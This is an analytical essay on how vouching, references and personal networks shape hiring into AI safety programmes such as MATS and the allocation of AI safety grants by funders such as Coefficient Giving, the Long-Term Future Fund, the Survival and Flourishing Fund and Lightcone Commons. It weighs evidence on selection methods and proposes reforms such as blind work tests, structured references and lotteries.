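A fellow may arrive knowing nobody and leave three months later with a mentor who has watched them work. The mentor's opinion then counts several times. MATS offers six more months of funding based partly on the mentor's evaluation, and accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply. The mentor may also be a co-author of the fellow's first paper and a referee for their first job. An employer could see the fellowship, the extension, the paper and the reference as four points in a candidate's favour, even though all four depend largely on the mentor's opinion.

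Mentors need endorsements too. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers asked to supervise a total of 223 MATS fellows, but the program expected to admit only 80. MATS chose mentors based on what experts from several parts of the field thought of different research directions. If those experts share a blind spot, they may pass it on through the mentors to the next group of fellows.

A place at MATS shows only that somebody liked the application, because MATS awards places before the fellows have done any work there. People who never call the mentor may still treat the place as an endorsement. In three cohorts, the information in applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. These figures may be too high, since each formula was fitted to fewer than 70 people and would probably do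 worse on the next cohort. The comparison leaves out everybody MATS rejected, so a place may still distinguish someone from the average applicant, but it is much less help in choosing between two fellows.

The mentor's rating should be more useful, because it comes after the work. MATS mentors score fellows on technical skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. Fellows who are good at one thing may tend to be good at the others, or a mentor who admires someone's experiments may also rate their commitment highly. An employer who cares about commitment in particular should ask the mentor for an example of it.

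### References from inside the field

Newcomers often have to use referees whom nobody in alignment knows. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) listed a manager from a summer internship at an insurance company and a professor from an undergraduate project unrelated to safety.

Applicants without a referee at an AI safety organisation seem to be at a disadvantage. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 7.2% of them, compared with 19.6% of applicants who had such a referee, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Still, 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked had no such referee. Mentors may trust familiar names, or people who already know someone in the field may be better prepared.

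MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* offers a rough check, from an earlier cohort, on whether mentors were lowering the bar for applicants with insider referees. If they had been, those fellows should have done worse once they started, but they did slightly better, with an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31 for the rest. Referee type did not help predict ratings once the analysis accounted for central reviewers' scores of the applications. The comparison covered only 59 fellows and recorded where the referees worked, not what they wrote. It shows no sign of favouritism, but it also gives little reason to prefer a candidate because of a referee's employer.

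### What employers say for hiring through contacts

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others, which made them reluctant to hire anyone who might need much help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

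Vouching appeals to employers partly because it is fast, whereas vetting strangers takes senior researchers away from supervising. Employers also want people who share their aims, and some jobs require knowledge that is hard to get from reading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that people who run training programmes or advise donors need to know who is doing what in the field and which skills it will soon lack, and that no other field teaches this.

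The argument about supervision is persuasive, because a small team can lose months to a bad hire. The argument about tacit knowledge is weaker. A candidate can understand how a field works without being known in it, and a test could check that understanding by asking which of three training programmes to fund and why. The interviews also collected impressions rather than measurements, and MATS benefits when employers value the references its mentors provide.

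Some of the same employers doubted that three months is long enough. A fellow who does well under close supervision may be unable to work alone, and a short project may not reveal this. Others wanted shorter trials of four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

### What applicants say against it

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* gives one pseudonymous applicant's view. The writer, who designs AI products and wants to use them to help animals, says a safety organisation rejected her three times in nine months while describing one of her products in its fundraising material. It then suggested her as a volunteer graphic designer. She says another programme rejected her, then admitted her without explanation after she asked for feedback. She thinks the field picks people by referral and then calls the result impact.

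We have only her side, and she doesn't name the organisations, so nobody can check whether they had good reasons. The reversed decision is the most telling detail because it suggests that the first decision was close to arbitrary, though it doesn't show that the programme favoured its friends.

Experienced people made similar complaints in the interview study of 13 career changers mentioned earlier. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another held back criticism of an organisation because it also acted as a referee and was in close touch with other possible employers. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test a candidate's values really tested whether they knew the community, for example by asking about events and using its vocabulary.

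The study can't show how common any of this is. Most of the career changers came forward after the interviewers had published an article on the subject, which probably attracted people with complaints. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Employers in the study complained too, including about candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés. One organisation found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in trials. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that the usual measures of earlier experience predict later performance poorly. Fifteen years in another job may therefore be a weaker reason to hire someone than that person thinks.

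Similar complaints appeared in 2022, when *EA is too reliant on personal connections* criticised effective altruism, especially the part concerned with human survival, for letting friendships replace open selection. The post accepted that employers should care whether candidates believe in their mission, but objected to treating community membership as proof of that belief. One reply described a programme that preferred referees its organiser knew. Other commenters thought that academic funders were just as closed in their own way, or that looser hiring would bring in people who didn't share the movement's aims.

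MATS held its first open application round in the summer of 2022 and admitted a third of applicants, compared with about one in eighteen in 2026. Each mentor's team used to sort its own applications, but MATS now scores them centrally before mentors see them. Still, more open calls haven't replaced vouching. Employers say a trusted colleague's word still counts for more than anything an outsider can put in an application.

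### How well each method predicts performance

Psychologists have compared ways of choosing staff for about a century. They usually report the correlation between candidates' scores and supervisors' later ratings of their performance, where 0 means the scores don't predict the ratings at all and 1 means they predict them perfectly.

For many years the standard figures came from Schmidt (1998), a review written with John Hunter. AIEH's *Reference Checking Evidence* gives the review's estimates for three common methods. The last column shows what these estimates mean for an employer choosing between two randomly selected candidates, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

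| Method | Correlation, 1998 estimate | Chance that the candidate with the higher score performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0 | 50% |
| Reference check | 0.26 | 58% |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 67% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 68% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is another name for a work test.

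These estimates now look too high. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, whose scores are more alike than those of all applicants, and this makes any method look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that their 2022 analysis found flaws in how earlier reviews had done this, and that the corrected estimates are often quite different. According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, structured interviews may now be the best single predictor. (SIOP is a society of organisational psychologists.)

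MATS had the same difficulty with a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but that among the fellows the scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS therefore couldn't use the test to tell its better fellows from its weaker ones. Coding ability may still matter, because someone who got in with a poor score must have had other strengths, which could hide the value of coding among those admitted.

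Letters of recommendation predict academic performance poorly. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined the existing studies in *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, with outcomes that included grades and research productivity. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) summarises the result as a weak relationship that adds little to what test scores and grades already predict. Letters helped somewhat more in predicting which graduate students would finish their degrees, which seems to depend on motivation. The referral experiments found something similar about reliability. The meta-analysis's estimates are rough because most of its analyses drew on only five or six studies.

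References are more useful when the employer structures them. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Reference Checking* recommends basing the questions on the job, asking the same ones about every applicant and scoring the answers in a standard way. It also notes that people speak more candidly by phone.

None of these figures comes from alignment research, and they are open to the same doubts as the referral experiments, because research ideas can take years to judge and a laboratory may care mostly about finding one exceptional person.

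Studies of hiring methods are even less informative about integrity. Schmidt's review rated integrity tests highly, but the correlation of 0.65 it gave for combining one with a test of general mental ability was with job performance. Jan Hendrik Schön's managers at Bell Labs would have given him superb ratings in 2001, and a method that predicted those ratings perfectly would have recommended him.

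### A hiring round in numbers

Suppose a small alignment organisation wants to hire one researcher. It advertises widely, and 200 people fill in a half-hour form. Twenty of them (10%) would be excellent. The numbers in this example are invented, but the test is about as accurate as the research suggests a good one might be.

1. Somebody spends two minutes on each form, checking only for basic requirements such as being able to program. This removes 80 people, including two excellent ones whose forms were unclear.
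2. The remaining 120 take a two-hour work test on a small piece of the job, such as finding out why an experiment gave a strange result. The markers see no names, employers or referees. Suppose that scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, which is below the 1998 figure for work samples. The ten best scorers would then include about four of the 18 excellent candidates. A random ten would include one or two.
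3. The employer calls three referees for each of the ten and asks the same questions about what they saw the candidate do. At least one referee must come from outside the candidate's circle. Suppose that three of the four excellent candidates get strong references, and so do three of the other six.

| Stage | Candidates left | Excellent | Employer's hours | Candidates' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
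| Open call | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0 | 100 |
| Basic requirements | 120 | 18 (15%) | 7 | 0 |
| Blind work test | 10 | 4 (40%) | 45 | 240 |
| Structured references | 6 | 3 (50%) | 15 | 0 |

The employer spends 67 hours, including 15 to write the test, and has an even chance of hiring someone excellent. The test screens out 14 excellent people, so no one should take a rejection as a verdict on a candidate's ability. The candidates together spend 340 hours, nearly all of it for nothing, so the employer should keep the test short and preferably pay candidates to take it.

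A couple of phone calls to the strict voucher from earlier sections would take perhaps two hours and raise a candidate's chance of being excellent from 10% to 31%. Hiring this way is reasonable if the voucher really is strict, but a lenient one would raise the chance only to 14%. Spending 67 hours instead also seems reasonable, since that is about 4% of the new researcher's first working year, and it gives employers better odds and lets them consider people whom no voucher has met.

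The employer can also ask colleagues for names and invite those people to take the same blind test. If the strict voucher and the test make unrelated mistakes, someone whom the voucher endorses and who scores as well as the top ten has roughly a 60% chance of being excellent.

It is harder to say whether someone who vouches for an applicant should be able to overrule a test. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that in summer 2026, 14 people trained by one MATS mentor failed the programme's scoring of applications, but eight of them still ended up on a mentor's list. The mentor who trained them may have known something that the scores missed. But this mentor runs a separate selection process, and may simply have chosen familiar trainees. The trainees' later ratings would help to settle this, though 14 people is a very small group.

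References only slightly raise the odds of hiring someone excellent in this round. They are mainly useful for catching problems that a two-hour test can't reveal. Suppose one of the ten finalists has a habit of hiding bad results. Two referees from the same laboratory have seen the same things, and there is a 30% chance that they noticed the habit and will admit it. A third referee from an earlier job has an independent 30% chance. Adding the third referee raises the employer's chance of hearing about the problem from 30% to 51%.

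Newcomers may do well here. For example, yeedrag's manager at the insurance company has no friends in alignment to protect and nothing to gain from the field's good opinion. The calls will also produce false alarms. If each of the two sources wrongly raises a concern about 5% of honest people, about one of the nine honest finalists will be unfairly accused. The employer should therefore look into a concern before acting on it.

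### When candidates use AI on the test

If candidates do the test at home, the employer may be marking a language model's work. About half of the MATS applicants who reached the mentors on its main research track took a test of research judgement, in which they assessed an imaginary research project. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 for misusing AI. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that those 24 averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 for candidates in the top grade. Mentors ranked only three of the flagged applicants, presumably because they knew about the flags.

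Nobody knows how many others used AI without getting caught. At the 6% rate at which MATS flagged people, seven of the 120 test-takers in the invented hiring round would have used it. If all seven got the top scores and nobody noticed, they would take seven of the ten places on the shortlist, and the number of excellent people on it would fall from about four to two.

The test required judgement rather than code, so an employer can't avoid the problem by setting a more thoughtful question. It would be better to watch candidates take the test on a video call and then have them explain their reasoning for ten minutes. If the job involves working with AI, they could use it openly while the employer sees whether they catch its mistakes. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. An employer would learn more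 from a paid trial of several weeks, but few people with a job, a family or visa problems can take one.

### What to test and what to ask

An employer can test directly whether someone can program, write clearly or find the flaw in an experiment. A voucher's opinion of these skills is mostly an easier but less accurate substitute for a test. Discretion and honesty under pressure are harder to test, because candidates know they are being tested and will behave well for two hours. A safety researcher may see an unreleased model or find a result that embarrasses the employer, and the best evidence of what she will do is how she acted in a similar situation.

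It is better to ask a referee about a time when a result the candidate was counting on didn't hold up, what she told people, and who else saw it, than to ask whether she is honest, which invites a compliment. Only referees who were there can describe such an episode. Former junior colleagues may know more about this than a famous supervisor, since people tend to be on their best behaviour with whoever controls their funding. Fellowship references have the same weakness, because the mentor helps decide who gets an extension.

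Evidence from alignment supports some of this advice, but much of it comes from other fields.

| Advice | Evidence from alignment | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consider people without insider referees | Most applicants whom mentors ranked had none (MATS) | Referrers in Malawi overlooked suitable women |
| Set a blind work test | Weak: a judgement test predicted mentors' choices, and nobody has yet compared it with later work (MATS) | Reviews of hiring for ordinary jobs |
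| Watch candidates take it | Applicants flagged for using AI matched the top grade (MATS) | AI made written applications less informative |
| Ask every referee the same questions | Employers' opinions only (MATS) | Government guidance (OPM) |
| Call someone outside the candidate's circle | None | Calculations about judges who share information |

The last piece of advice has the least direct support, although it would be easy to study. Employers could pool their records of what each referee said, note which referees came from outside the field, and check after two years whose warnings were right.

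## Vouching in alignment grantmaking

Grantmakers have even more reason than employers to ask who an applicant is and who will vouch for her. An employer can have an applicant do two hours of the real job and assess the result, but a grantmaker rarely can, because the work it funds may take two years and has not started.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes, and thought the number might be 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders and advisers. He had just left Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder. Coefficient gave more than $400 million in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide by 80,000 Hours, a charity whose main funder is Coefficient.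 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote under the username lukeprog that it expected to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026 from Good Ventures alone.

If 30 to 60 people have to place $1 billion in 230 working days, each must find a good use for between $72,000 and $145,000 a day. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other things, such as hiring and advising grantees. If the others did the same, those figures would rise to about $109,000 and $217,000.

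This shortage of time favours people whom grantmakers already know, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a grantmaker has 150 hours for a funding round. She or her colleagues know 20 of the applicants, and she can assess each of those in five hours. A stranger takes her ten hours, because she first has to find out who he is. If everyone is equally promising, it makes sense to begin with the 20 known applicants, which takes 100 hours and leaves time for five strangers. With 300 hours she could assess the same 20 and 20 strangers, so the shortage almost entirely affects strangers.

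### The dispute over the bottleneck

Hazell regularly saw proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were plausibly good enough to fund. Muehlhauser argued that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. That fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money, and he asked why Coefficient can't do the same if that works. Muehlhauser answered that some of these groups want other funders so they depend less on Coefficient, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for a review. He also expected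 new staff to spend much of their time creating organisations, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

Alexander's own grant programme provides some evidence for Muehlhauser's view. It funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it turned down some good ideas because the evaluators couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

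Marcus Abramovitch objected on different grounds. He estimated that the field had about 28 full-time workers for each grantmaker, many of them at companies or in government, where they need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the comparison should use the number of people who would work in the field if someone funded them, which is much harder to count.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the field had plenty of money and too few strong applicants. In that case, extra grantmakers are useful only if they can get good new projects started, and he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they could. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, had earlier reported both problems. Staff time limited its technical safety grants, but when the staff looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects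 that were ready to start.

Coefficient's own hiring shows why the argument is so hard to settle. In May 2026 it extended its deadline for grantmaking jobs because it had too few applications. It received more than 1,500 in total, according to a rejection email that a commenter later posted. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned because too few meet its standard, and that a weak hire would use up managers' scarce time. Coefficient is therefore short of both grantmakers and grant applicants it trusts with money, and both shortages depend on how sure it wants to be of people before it hires or funds them.

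One inexpensive test would be to pay temporary evaluators to assess 40 proposals that Coefficient turned down for lack of time. If 15 met Coefficient's standard, it would need more grantmakers, but if only one did, Scher would probably be right.

### Open calls and headhunting at Coefficient

Coefficient finds projects in two main ways. In an open call, it works roughly like this:

1. Coefficient publishes a request for proposals, and a single request can bring in 500.
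2. A grantmaker judges whether the plan is worth carrying out and whether these people can do it. On the second point she consults references, people who have worked closely with the applicants, and experts with no stake in the outcome.
3. She may ask for a different budget, or make part of the money depend on reaching a milestone.
4. She writes a recommendation, and senior colleagues approve or refuse it.

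Endorsement enters at the second step, when the grantmaker listens to referees, and again at the fourth, when she vouches for the grant herself. Hazell points out that a grant may look obvious to someone who has spent months on a subject but not to the chief executive who has to approve it. The chief executive relies partly on the grantmaker's record, as the grantmaker relied on the referee's.

In headhunting, which grantmakers call active grantmaking, Coefficient identifies a gap in the field, looks for someone to found an organisation to fill it, and helps that person start. It has moved towards this method and closed an open call on AI governance partly to make time for it. With this method, people vouch for a potential founder before there is any proposal, and anyone they don't mention won't find out that the project existed.

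Kim (2026) objects in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that this works only if grantmakers happen to know suitable people. Even when they do, a grantmaker may persuade someone to apply and then discover that the person isn't right for the job.

Muehlhauser writes, however, that much of Coefficient's success with headhunting has come from "finding people outside our immediate networks". If this holds up, it is an important counterexample to the idea that headhunters fund their friends. But he mentions it in a footnote without giving a number, and Coefficient decided which projects counted as successes. Someone outside an immediate network may still be a friend of a friend. Finding founders that way would fit the results of LinkedIn's experiments on moderately weak ties and jobs, but it wouldn't help a founder with no ties. A list of the founders and how Coefficient first heard of each would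 show how far its search reached.

Kim would separate the plan from the person who carries it out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already accepts proposals from people who don't want to run the project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each published idea, then helps find a leader. An unknown person with a good idea therefore doesn't need anyone to vouch for her. But somebody still has to choose the leader, and acquaintance matters most in that choice. A plan may also suffer when its author hands it to a stranger who understands it less well.

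A commenter on Kim's post, damc4, would drop references. He argues that referees have almost no incentive to be honest, and that people who knew someone as a software engineer can't tell whether that person would make a good founder. He would rather give small sums to many people, or pay for good work after it is done. Paying afterwards would remove most of the guesswork, but an applicant without savings couldn't afford to wait.

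### Referees and friends at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, many of them to individuals. From January 2022 to April 2023 it funded 327 grants, averaging about $37,000, and accepted 37.4% of applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. According to Austin's notes on the fund, which have question marks in places, each application went to one of about five part-time managers, who could send a version of it to referees for comment. So one manager and two or three referees might largely decide how a researcher spent the next year.

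The fund had few managers and the field was small, so friendships were bound to create conflicts of interest. The fund's general rules already barred managers from proposing grants to an organisation that had employed them in the past 12 months or on whose board they sat, though they could still argue against such a grant. A 2020 draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, was meant to cover a wider range of conflicts.

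In one case the fund described, a manager is a close friend of an applicant. She takes no part in the decision, but she still reads the version of the application that goes to referees and tells the manager in charge what she thinks. In a harder case, a manager shares a house with the applicant and is the only person who knows the subject. The fund would discuss that conflict carefully and might let the manager stay involved.

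A critic of the policy replied that a judge who withdraws from a case also stays out of the debate. If the other managers know nothing about the subject, they will probably take the friend's word, and her withdrawal will change little. He wanted the other managers to do the research themselves, which would have been a lot of work for a fund with five part-time staff.

The LTFF is closing in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now make many of the kinds of grants that once came almost entirely from the LTFF. Its successor will have a full-time team and will make fast, early grants, accepting that some will fail, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Full-time staff should have more time to check what a colleague with a conflict of interest tells them.

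### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method, the S-process, lets several evaluators, called recommenders, disagree without having to vote.

1. The recommenders skim all the applications and study some of them closely.
2. For each application she studies, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. The first $50,000 might keep a team together, while the fifth might achieve almost nothing.
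3. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend money, each putting the next dollar where her own curves are highest.
4. They discuss the results, using a vote to decide what to discuss first, and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to show how much he wants to entrust to each, and can adjust the final amounts.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous. In the S-process, a recommender can use her share of the money to fund a project she loves, even if the others haven't studied it and it would lose a vote. This protects unusual projects from a shared blind spot, but it also lets one recommender get a friend's project funded unless her colleagues talk her out of it or the funder steps in.

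To be evaluated on equal terms, applicants usually first need an endorsement in the form of a speculation grant, an early payment from one of a group of people to whom the fund has given small budgets. Recommenders can now admit applicants who don't have one. But Oliver Habryka, whose team helped build the software, wrote in July 2026 that he still wouldn't tell anyone that the speculation grant was optional "in any meaningful way".

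The fund also promises to match outside donations to some projects, for example at two dollars for one (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2026). Part of the money then depends on outside donors giving their own, which is a stronger endorsement than praise alone.

### Regranting in public

In regranting, individuals choose grants without going through a committee. Manifund publishes how much each regrantor gave and why, whereas the FTX Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private. One Manifund regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and explained that his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", one of whom he named.

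This admission was useful because another donor who had already heard from that colleague would know not to count Becker's opinion as fully separate. On a private list of endorsements, the two opinions would have looked independent. Becker supplied the whole $150,000, so the group needed to convince only him and the people he listened to. That makes regranting fast, but it also makes it easy for a group in the wrong city to miss out.

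### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to more funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with a new round every three months. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators and let them choose. Nobody can veto another funder's grant.

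When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, one funder might have $3 million to give and want the project to get up to $100,000, while the other has $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000.

| | Funder with $3 million | Funder with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
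| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The rule is meant to stop each funder from waiting for the other to pay. It doesn't quite succeed, because the larger funder could pretend to have no interest, let the smaller one cover all $150,000, and keep its $75,000 for something else. Funders can respond to each other's changes until everyone approves the result, which makes this harder but not impossible. One benefit of the rule is that a funder who trusts an inflated endorsement pays for the mistake. If the smaller funder went up to $150,000 only because an evaluator overpraised a friend, the smaller funder pays all of the extra $50,000.

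Trust also saves funders a lot of time. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings an evaluator they already trust can finish in two or three hours. A funder who has to learn which evaluators to trust should allow about ten hours, and one who wants to judge the projects directly should allow about 50. Funders can read the evaluators' reasoning and watch their debates before committing any money, so new donors don't have to rely on reputation alone. However, Habryka chooses the evaluators unless a funder brings one, so funders who use the evaluators he chooses still depend on his endorsement. An earlier programme from the same organisation, described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, chose evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees.

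Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes this as better pay than almost anything else in the nonprofit world. An evaluator whom funders trust with $1 million earns $20,000 whether the projects succeed or fail. Unlike the performance-based fees in Kolkata, this pay depends on skill at persuading funders rather than skill at choosing projects. A record of bad choices should eventually lose an evaluator business, but rounds come every three months and research can take years.

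By default, evaluators can see each other's rankings, and in later rounds they will be able to read many of the earlier comments about an applicant. This helps them catch each other's mistakes but also makes them more likely to repeat them. Hiding others' rankings until an evaluator has submitted her own would reduce this copying with almost no downside.

Lightcone Commons has decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. The projects have barely begun, so it is too early to tell whether the evaluators chose well.

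These ways of deciding also overlap more than they appear to. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the biggest funders in the first round, and the Long-Term Future Fund put in about $2 million. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* announced that Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, had joined as an evaluator under the name thezvi. Lightcone also imported applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. That spares applicants some paperwork, but someone turned down by one funder may face the same judges at the next. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. If so, their money may run out at the same time.

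### Can anyone check a grantmaker's judgement?

It would matter less that the same people keep judging research plans if judging them were a reliable skill. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which AI models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would do so 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

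Random guessing would usually get between 37 and 55 of the 92 pairs right. The best model got about 55, which is barely distinguishable from luck, so funders can't yet delegate this part of the job to a model. The score below chance may mean very little.

The figure for people matters more for vouching. A judge who matches the labels 77% of the time disagrees with them on nearly one pair in four, so a grantmaker who asks one voucher which of two plans is better should expect a fair number of wrong answers, even from someone honest, informed and careful. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would match the labels 87% of the time, and five would reach 92%. Judges from one circle share some of their errors, so the gain from asking more of them would be smaller.

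TASTE scores people by their agreement with experts, so if all the experts overrate one kind of research, a person who overrates it too will score well. It also compares only plans, so it doesn't measure how well people judge an applicant's reliability, which vouchers usually know more about.

Reviewers in other sciences have also found it hard to agree. In 2003 Upali Jayasinghe, Herbert Marsh and Nigel Bond analysed about 10,000 reviews of proposals to the Australian Research Council and found a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' ratings of the same proposal. If ratings follow a bell curve, two such reviewers would agree on which of two proposals was better only about 56% of the time. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings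 of two different ones. But all 25 had eventually won funding, and good applications are harder to tell apart than applications of mixed quality. That is also a reason not to compare these results too closely with TASTE's 77%.

### Chosen reviewers, hidden names and lotteries

The Australian data are also relevant to references. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) found that the only major systematic bias came from reviewers nominated by the applicants. Those reviewers' ratings were inflated and unreliable, and had little validity. Anna Severin and colleagues (2020) examined 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation and also found that nominated reviewers gave higher scores. The foundation stopped letting applicants nominate reviewers.

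An applicant's referee is in effect a reviewer whom the applicant nominated and knows personally. That personal tie is easier to justify in a referee than in a reviewer, because referees know things about the applicant that a stranger can't. But the findings give grantmakers good reason to choose some of the people they call. For instance, they could ask an applicant for a list of everyone on her last project and call someone she didn't recommend.

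Hiding applicants' names has had mixed results. Richard Nakamura and colleagues (2021) tested it with 1,200 applications to the National Institutes of Health. Reviewers gave White scientists better scores than Black scientists on the standard applications. Removing identifying details cut the gap by about half, because White applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Some White applicants may have been benefiting from a famous name or institution, or they may have written their applications to make the most of their identity, so the edited versions read badly. Reviewers could still sometimes guess who the applicants were, as they often would in alignment.

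In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the clearly excellent proposals and reject the clearly poor ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of its applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022.

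In *Lottery before peer review* (2025), Finn Luebber and colleagues studied a German funder of university teaching that reversed the order, drawing lots among short outlines and then reviewing full proposals from the winners only. Compared with an earlier round without a lottery, more of the applicants and winners were women, and the estimated cost of applying and reviewing fell by about two-thirds. The funder didn't assign the two methods at random, so other changes between the rounds may explain part of the difference in who applied. The saving is easier to believe because far fewer people had to write a full proposal.

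Suppose a funder accepts 10 of 100 proposals outright, rejects 50 and draws 10 winners from the middle 40. With a strict ranking, a friend who moved a proposal from 25th place to 20th would turn a rejection into a grant. With the lottery, the proposal has a 25% chance in either place. A friend could still help a lot by lifting it into the top ten, so favouritism would matter at the edges of the middle group instead of throughout it. A lottery also can't help anyone who never applied, and a skilled liar would be as likely to win it as anyone else.

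### What reforms would cost

A funder that wants to tell strict vouchers from lenient ones could write down every endorsement and score it later. This requires specific predictions, such as "70% likely to release a working tool by next December", rather than praise like "She's brilliant". Recording a prediction takes a few minutes per call, and somebody has to check the results. Evidence also builds up slowly. In the example used throughout, 31% of the strict voucher's candidates turn out to be excellent, compared with 14% of the lenient one's. At five endorsements a year, it would take eight years to collect the roughly 40 needed to tell with 90% confidence which kind of voucher someone is. Predictions about deadlines and finished work would give useful answers sooner.

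People who know that a funder scores their recommendations may recommend only safe candidates or stop advising the funder. Scoring probabilities helps with the first problem, because a voucher who gives a strange project a 20% chance of success isn't penalized over time if one in five such projects works. It doesn't keep people from withdrawing, so a funder that depends on twenty people would do better to show each voucher only their own score.

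On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If a project that received $10,000 from that budget does well in the next round, the first $10,000 it wins refills the budget. Grants are judged within about three months, but the judgment consists of other evaluators' opinions, so the people who do best may be those who can guess what their colleagues will like.

Disclosure with partial recusal is meant to limit favouritism and capture. A grantmaker with a tie to an applicant would declare it and, like the adviser to a hiring committee, give evidence without voting. A colleague would have to spend some hours on the case, and the grantmaker would give up some privacy. The best argument against this approach came from the critic of the Long-Term Future Fund's policy, who said that colleagues who know nothing about the subject will just accept the grantmaker's word.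 The funder could require one of those colleagues to confirm at least one important claim with somebody who has no tie to the applicant. If nobody without a tie can confirm one, the funder should at least record that it relied on a friend of the applicant.

When a funder's usual vouchers share blind spots, it needs a voucher from another circle. Finding and calling one more person takes an hour or two. But an outsider may not understand alignment research or may think the whole subject silly, so a funder that gave outsiders a veto could lose its best projects. Kim's distinction between the plan and the person helps here. Even with no view on alignment, an applicant's former manager at a hospital can describe how the applicant behaved when a project failed, and a statistician can say whether an experiment could answer its question.

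None of this reaches people who have no one to vouch for them. A funder could set aside a share of its money for them. An open call can attract applicants from many places. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, held one for its first round of alignment grants, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60.

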